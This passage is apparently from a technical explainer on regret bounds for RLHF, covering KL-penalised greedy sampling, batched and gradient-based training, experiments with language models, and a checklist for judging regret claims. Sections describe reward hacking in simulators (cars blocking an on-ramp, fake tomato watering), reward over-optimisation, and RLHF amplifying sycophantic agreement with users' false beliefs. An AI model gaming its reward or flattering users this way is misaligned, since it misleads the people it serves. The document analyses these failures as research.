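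| $\eta$ | Penalty weight $1/\eta$ | $\eta e^{2\eta}$ | $\eta e^{\eta}$ | Rounds before the published bound helps | Rounds before the sharper bound helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 million | 370,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 110,000 | 740 | 22 billion | 43 million |
| 50 | 0.02 | $1.3\times10^{45}$ | $2.6\times10^{23}$ | $5\times10^{51}$ | $2\times10^{29}$ |

Li and Yan cite an optimal penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. These weights correspond to $\eta$ between 50 and 100. At $\eta=100$, the published factor is about $7\times10^{88}$.

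The comparison also depends on how the rewards are scaled, because the exponent is $2\eta$ times the range of the scores. If InstructGPT's rewards spanned only 0.1, a weight of 0.02 would give the same exponent as $\eta=5$ in the table. But even a range of 1 is narrow, since it limits win rates to 73%. A range of 5 allows win rates up to 99.3%, and a weight of 0.02 then gives an exponent of 500, compared with 100 at a range of 1.

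A wider range also includes flatter parts of $\sigma$, which increases the factor for converting squared probability errors into squared score errors. This factor is about 30 in the constant $24e^2$. At a range of 5, it is $\kappa^2$, or about 23,000.

The greedy bounds are most useful when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time, and that response scores 1 while all others score 0. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the best response 2.7% of the time at $\eta=1$, 60% at $\eta=5$ and almost always at $\eta=50$.

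### When a √T bound is more informative

Choosing the second response differently removes the exponential in $\eta$. In BT-UCB, an algorithm from *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, the learner again draws the first response from the greedy policy, then picks the second response whose score difference from the first is most uncertain. By formula (6), the round's loss is at most $\eta/2$ times the largest squared error in any score difference from the first response. The learner compares the pair for which that error could be largest, so the proof does not have to transfer errors from one policy to another.

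The penalised regret of BT-UCB is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\eta\,d_E L,\ \sqrt{T\,d_E L}\Big\}, \qquad L = \log(NT/\delta).$$

Finding the most uncertain second response requires searching all possible responses, which is impractical for a language model. The second response also does not count towards the regret, however bad it is.

The $\sqrt T$ bound is the smaller of the two when $T<\eta^2d_EL$. If rewards are linear in $d=20$ features and we take both $d_E$ and $L$ to be $d\log T$, ignoring constants, it is smaller for the first 46,000 rounds at $\eta=1$, 2.1 million at $\eta=5$ and 390 million at $\eta=50$. So at InstructGPT's penalty weights, with rewards between 0 and 1, the $\sqrt T$ bound is more informative for any realistic number of human comparisons. At $\eta=50$, it stays smaller than the published greedy bound until about $10^{95}$ rounds.

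The same trade-off explains why a $\log T$ bound is compatible with the $d\sqrt T$ lower bound on score regret. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability $p$, a policy's score regret exceeds its penalised regret by at most $\log(1/p)/\eta$ per round. Ignoring logarithms in $T$, the total score regret of the learned policy is then at most of order

$$\eta d^2 + \frac{T\log(1/p)}{\eta}.$$

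The first term grows with $\eta$ and the second shrinks. The best choice of $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{T\log(1/p)}/d$, which gives $d\sqrt{T\log(1/p)}$. The penalty therefore does not let the learner find the highest-scoring policy faster than the lower bound allows.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* also compares greedy sampling with the optimistic method of Zhao and colleagues in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and observed rewards. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate values of $\eta$. When the penalty was weak enough, the optimistic method did better because the greedy policy could settle on a poor response.

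### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (April 2026) proves that greedy learning can keep total regret below a fixed limit for all $T$. This regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap in true score between the best response and the one that the fitted reward ranks highest after that round. Kang calls it temperature-zero regret because a Gibbs policy with no randomness would always choose the top-ranked response. The result does not cover penalised regret or the responses that the learner samples.

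Penalised regret can stop growing while the learner continues to sample worse responses. In the two-response example with $\eta=1$, a learner that has identified the better response still samples the worse one 27% of the time. Its penalised regret may keep growing even then, because estimating the probabilities accurately takes more data than ranking the two responses.

The theorem assumes that:

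- the judge follows Bradley–Terry, and the true reward belongs to the class that the learner fits;
- the class is compact, its rewards are continuous in the response, and the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit;
- under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt leads all others by at least some fixed margin.

Given the margin, a fitted reward that ranks the wrong response first predicts the judge's choices measurably worse than the true reward does. The probability that such a reward still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities is finite.

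The margin condition is much more restrictive than it looks because it must hold for every candidate reward, not just the true one. If one weight vector scores response P 1 point above Q and another scores Q 1 point above P, their average gives P and Q the same score. A linear class that contains all weight vectors up to some length therefore violates the condition. More generally, if the set of allowed weight vectors is connected, the condition holds only when they all agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem can apply to a finite list of rewards without near-ties, but not to the linear problem in the earlier sections.

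The fixed limit can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, the number of rounds in the bound grows as $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ here is the largest absolute score after subtracting the reference policy's average score. With $B=1$, this factor is about 3,000 at $\eta=1$, $2\times10^{17}$ at $\eta=5$ and $5\times10^{173}$ at $\eta=50$.

Kang tested the method on a linear reward with 25 weights and six possible responses, for $\eta$ between 1 and 3. The top-ranked response was almost always correct well before round 100. The theorem did not apply because the fitted class included all-zero weights, which tie every response, even though the true reward had a margin of 0.27. With finitely many prompts, as in the simulation, the proof also works if only the true reward has a margin. The regret bound then depends on the true reward and can become arbitrarily large as the rewards of the two best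 responses get closer.

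## What the bounds say about RLHF in practice

RLHF for language models usually has three stages, as Li and Yan describe. Developers fine-tune a model on written demonstrations, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's score under that reward model. Some developers repeat the last two stages with new comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the Llama series as successes of this approach. It adds that the answers usually vary only because the model samples at random, with no rule for choosing informative pairs to compare.

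Apart from the assumptions about $B$, $W$ and the judge, this kind of training departs from the theorem for known dynamics in up to four ways:

| Condition of the theorem | Usual practice | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Writing text appends a token; agents act in environments they don't know | Stands for text, useless for agents |
| Fixed, known features | The reward model learns its own features | Void |
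| A new pair after every answer | A few large batches | Weaker or void for regret; a bound on the final policy can survive |
| Exact search over all policies | Gradient training and random sampling | Weaker if only the optimisation is approximate; void without the selection rule |

### Known dynamics

When a language model writes a token, the next state is the old text with that token added, so the developer knows the dynamics exactly. The developer can estimate $\phi(\pi)$ by sampling $n$ answers and averaging their features, since summing over all possible answers is infeasible. The typical error is at most $B/\sqrt n$, or 1% of $B$ with 10,000 answers, and this step needs no judge.

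In the theorem, the two policies start from independently drawn states, but in RLHF both usually answer the same prompt. The proof still works because the average feature difference remains $\phi(\pi_t^1)-\phi(\pi_t^2)$ and the noise in the judge's choice still has mean zero.

An agent that browses the web or talks to a user over several turns can't know what the website or the user will send back, so the bound for unknown dynamics applies. That bound grows with the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens, which makes the bound useless for such agents.

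### Learned features

Many reward models have a linear last layer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), three of the four algorithms replace the output layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model with a linear one that produces a score. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, it would compute $\phi$, and the last layer would be $w$. But training updates the whole network, so $\phi$ keeps changing. The data matrix then mixes feature differences from different versions of $\phi$, and the guarantee doesn't apply because there is no fixed $w^*$ for the confidence set to contain.

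The 2026 theorems on duels with general reward functions don't need fixed features, but they replace $d$ with a complexity measure that can be enormous for neural networks. For example, when $w$ and $x$ have length 1, the score $\max(0, \langle w, x\rangle - 0.9)$ is zero except in a small cap of the sphere around $w$. The number of non-overlapping caps that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the dimension, and a learner can't tell from comparisons outside a cap whether it contains a good answer.

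Freezing the network fixes $\phi$, but then the true score may not be linear in those features. If the resulting errors in the predicted probabilities persist, the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. With 512 features, the lower bound for duels implies that no learner can guarantee an expected gap of 0.1 with fewer than about 760,000 comparisons. RLHF improves models with far fewer, so real tasks must be easier than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show why.

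### Batches instead of rounds

Asghari and colleagues compare three schedules. In offline RLHF, all comparisons are between answers from the starting model. In periodic RLHF, the developer retrains after every 25,600 comparisons and uses the new model to generate the next batch. In online RLHF, the developer updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

Suppose the learner collects comparisons in three equal batches, the first with the starting model. If that model scores one point below the best policy in each round, the first batch alone adds $T/3$ to the regret, so regret is linear in $T$. Unequal batches can lower this rate, even with only two batches. A first batch of $n$ comparisons leaves a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each remaining round, so total regret is of order $n + T/\sqrt n$. This is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives a rate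 of $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. The batching rule of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keeps the $\sqrt T$ rate, but it needs up to about 180 batches in the example with 20 features.

Developers may not mind losses during data collection if only paid raters see the answers. They care about the final policy, and for that a bound can survive. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the estimate $w_t^L$. Its estimated score is at least that of $\pi^*$, so whenever the confidence set contains $w^*$,

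$$\langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi), w^*\rangle \le \langle \phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi), w^*-w_t^L\rangle \le 2\kappa\beta_t\,\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

This bound holds for any number of batches, but its right-hand side is small only if past comparisons covered the direction in which the two policies differ. Comparisons between answers from the starting model may not cover that direction.

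### Gradient training instead of exact search

The theorem assumes the learner can find the most uncertain pair among all policies that could still be optimal. For methods that plan for one reward vector at a time, approximate training only weakens the guarantee. If each policy scores 0.05 below the best policy for its reward vector, regret grows by up to about $0.05\,T$, or 50,000 over a million rounds.

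Most RLHF has no selection rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The closest theory covers greedy sampling with a KL penalty, but it requires exact Gibbs policies, and its factor of $e^{2\eta}$ makes the bound useless at the penalty weights developers typically use.

Even an exact implementation must depart from the theorem to be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method, including its fallback to the most uncertain pair, in three small random environments. Each had 6 states, 3 actions, 4-step episodes and 729 policies, which the program could check one by one. The reward was linear, the dynamics were known, and the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model.

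The experiments had to multiply the theorem's confidence width by 0.001, because with the full width the learner never discarded a policy, as in the earlier example with ten features. Even after 50,000 rounds, the full width gives a margin of error more than eight times one policy's largest possible estimated lead over another. With the smaller width, the learner never discarded the best policy. Averaged over 20 random seeds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt t$ over the second half of each run. These results support the predicted rate but not the theorem's constants.

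### Preference-Based Reward Repair on harder tasks

The main experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use four tasks in which a plausible hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour, a failure known as reward hacking:

- In a pandemic simulator, the reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy keeps restrictions high when infections are low.
- In a diabetes simulator, the reward favours cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health.
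- In a traffic simulator, the reward is the average speed, and self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can slow down the motorway.
- In a grid world, the agent should water tomatoes, but the reward also counts tomatoes that only look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler.

The regret bound does not cover these experiments. They set $C_1 = 0$, so the learner always compares its current policy with the reference policy, and they use neural networks to represent the corrections to the reward.

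The simulated judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. In each iteration, the learner samples $k$ trajectories from each policy and the judge compares all $k^2$ pairs, which gives 361 comparisons in the traffic and grid tasks, 1,521 in the diabetes task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. These batches are less informative than their size suggests. For example, the 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, so their feature differences span at most 37 dimensions.

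The method beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one iteration of every task except traffic. No baseline significantly outperformed it after the first batch of preferences. The first results used three random seeds, and a later analysis used nine. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy. In the grid world, however, it failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward, and its performance fell when the judge became noisy enough to turn a 90% preference into a 75% one.

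One baseline, which learned a reward from scratch, shows what can go wrong when the learner has to find the features itself. The true reward in the grid world counts only the first visit to each tomato, but in all 1,800 of the baseline's comparisons, the trajectory with more visits to tomatoes won. The baseline learned to reward every visit, so its policy stayed at a single tomato. The comparisons had not separated the number of visits from the number of different tomatoes visited. A learner with both numbers as known features would have had a large uncertainty norm in the direction that separates them, and therefore a reason to test it.

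### Active exploration with language models

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, which has a different one. A reward model of similar size acted as the judge. After three iterations the results were:

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
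|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

The table's first two columns use the training judge, and the last two use other judges. Under the training judge, SE-POPO leads DPO by about one percentage point. The table has no error bars, so this difference could come from randomness in training. All three methods produced answers about twice as long as the starting model's, and SE-POPO's were 4% longer than DPO's. According to the paper, SE-POPO's exploration term encourages longer answers.

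The code draws both answers from the current model, whereas the theorem's algorithm keeps a fixed opponent within each stage. The code's exploration weight is 0.1 in the first iteration, 0.05 in the second and zero in the third, so the last iteration trains with the ordinary DPO loss. Chen and colleagues chose these weights and tuned XPO by performance on AlpacaEval, which is also one of the benchmarks in the table.

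A separate experiment with iterative DPO tested the theory's claim that weak opponents provide little information. When both answers came from the current model, the average reward rose from $-3.35$ to $-0.02$ between the second and third iterations. When one came from the starting model, it rose only from $-4.09$ to $-2.63$. (Judging by the paper's main results for the same method, the published table reverses the two third-iteration rewards, so they are swapped back here.) The win rates after the third iteration were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. This is the paper's clearest agreement between theory and experiment, but it supports the theory's claim about opponents rather than the exploration bonus.

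In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, choosing comparisons either at random or by a measure of uncertainty (active selection). Across several judges, active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help the fragile Gemma-2B model, whose average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed under active selection. With random pairs, some of that model's runs collapsed, and its average accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge.

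The tested method differs considerably from the theorem's rule. It chooses the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. That difference can be large without being uncertain, since the learner may already know well which answer is better. The result is therefore evidence against this method more than against choosing pairs by their uncertainty norm.

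Asghari and colleagues report a much larger benefit. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices according to Bradley–Terry. The algorithm chooses which answers to compare using estimates of how uncertain its rewards are. But it also updates both its reward model and its language model after every 64 comparisons, and adds a small positive constant to every training signal, without which online training eventually collapsed. The tenfold gain over offline training includes the benefit of all these changes. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, which is a fairer test of selection alone. The two results are therefore compatible, and current evidence is stronger for collecting fresh comparisons during training than for selecting them carefully.

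### Errors in the learned reward

Score regret is calculated from the judge's score, so it includes losses caused by differences between the learned reward and that score. It doesn't measure how far the judge's score is from what people want.

Over-optimisation is a failure of the first kind. As training pushes a model further towards high scores under an imperfect reward model, the true score first rises and then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how this depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and on the KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy. They found that the attainable gain in true score grows roughly as

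$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Their theory treats the scores of different answers as independent Gaussian variables, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the largest of $n$ Gaussian variables exceeds the mean by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. A separate bound limits the gain to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation can't increase the true reward and may exploit errors in the learned reward.

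In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this formula, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises the attainable gain by only 22%. The linear model leads to a much more optimistic prediction because $d$ weights determine every score. The same increase in data makes its bound on the remaining gap about ten times smaller.

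The experiments don't refute the linear model for online learning, because every answer came from the starting policy. In the theorem, the judge keeps comparing answers from the learner's current policies, which exposes errors that would persist in a fixed reward model. If offline RLHF follows this slow growth law, a small gain in reward can also look like a large gain in data efficiency. A method that gains 10% more reward from 200,000 comparisons would look 13 times as efficient, because offline training would need 2.6 million comparisons to match it.

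### Errors the judge makes consistently

More comparisons do not correct a judge's consistent errors. Suppose one feature records whether an answer agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and the judge gives agreement an extra half point. $w^*$ then includes this half point, so the best policy agrees with the false belief, and a learner that corrects the user incurs regret.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this case for the KL-penalised objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over its agreeing answers, where $r$ is the learned reward, and $m_0$ the same average over all its other answers. The optimal policy changes the probability of agreement by

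$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing adds half a point to the reward, so that the judge prefers the response that agrees in 62% of otherwise equal pairs. The optimal policy for each $\eta$ has zero penalised regret, and it agrees 41% of the time at $\eta=1$, 84% at $\eta=5$ and practically always at $\eta=50$.

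When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is stronger, rare answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. For example, suppose 30% of answers agree before optimisation. Every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 1% of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0, for a lower average of 0.05. Agreement falls slightly at $\eta=0.1$ but rises to 46% at $\eta=1$.

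In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement and that this bias shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that keeps it from rising above the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. By the judge's score, the corrected policy has positive regret whenever the penalty changes it. Regret bounds count this deliberate loss the same way as a failure to learn.

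The damage can extend beyond agreement to accuracy on general benchmarks. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of the comparisons it scored, but their benchmark accuracy sometimes fell by more than 10 points.

### A checklist for regret claims

The questions below can help readers judge a regret claim in an RLHF paper. The answers are for DEPO, the data-dependent exploration method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds an uncertainty bonus to online DPO.

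1. **What does the regret measure?** It measures how much less often the learner's answer beats an opponent's answer than the best policy's would. The opponent's own losses don't count. If the opponent is weak, a small regret of this kind can hide a large gap in score.

2. **What does the theorem assume?** It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a reward that is linear in known features, and a finite list of candidate rewards that includes the true one.

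3. **How does the bound depend on the range of the reward?** The main term without further conditions is of order $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$, where $S$ limits the score differences. The exponential factor multiplies $\sqrt T$, so the bound has the weakness that newer algorithms for duels avoid.

4. **Do the extra conditions improve the bound?** If the comparisons always vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, on average, the paper replaces $d\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a fixed term of $\sqrt d/\gamma^2$. But feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squares over $d$ perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The new main term is therefore at least $d\sqrt T$, and the condition can improve the bound by logarithmic factors at most. With 512 features, the fixed term is at least 5.9 million, while the regret can't exceed 1 per round.

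5. **Is the algorithm in the experiments the one in the theorem?** The code uses frozen features from a language model, reduced to 512 dimensions, and trains for three iterations. It also replaces the theorem's confidence width with a formula that sets the typical bonus to about 0.02. This number enters the training objective inside $\sigma$, where it changes the weight of a typical comparison by at most 2%. The uncertainty estimate therefore has very little influence on training. Most of the effect must come from the rest of the exploration term, which raises the probability of the opponent's answers whether or not they are uncertain.

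6. **Do the measurements show the proposed mechanism?** The paper reports that DEPO's comparisons cover more directions than those of other methods, with an effective dimension of 81% of $d$. It also reports that the top 10 directions contain 59% of the total variation and the top 50 contain 72%. These figures are incompatible. If 10 directions contain 59%, the effective dimension by the paper's formula is at most 29, or 6% of 512.

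7. **Are the gains larger than the noise?** On held-out prompts, DEPO's win rate is 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for the method of Chen and colleagues, and both have a reported spread of about 0.5. The baseline figures need care. For the first two iterations, all 12 average rewards of the three baselines agree to two decimals with those that Chen and colleagues had published, although the reported spreads range from 0.10 to 0.37. New runs would almost never agree so closely, so the table probably reuses the earlier averages.

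8. **Who is the judge?** In the main experiments, one reward model labels the training comparisons and also computes the win rates, so the results can't reveal its consistent errors. A second experiment, on programming problems, prefers whichever program passes more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, compared with 58.4% for the next best method, and 9.7% of the hard ones, compared with 9.4%. Test results are harder to flatter than a reward model. They also have no random noise of the Bradley–Terry kind, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.
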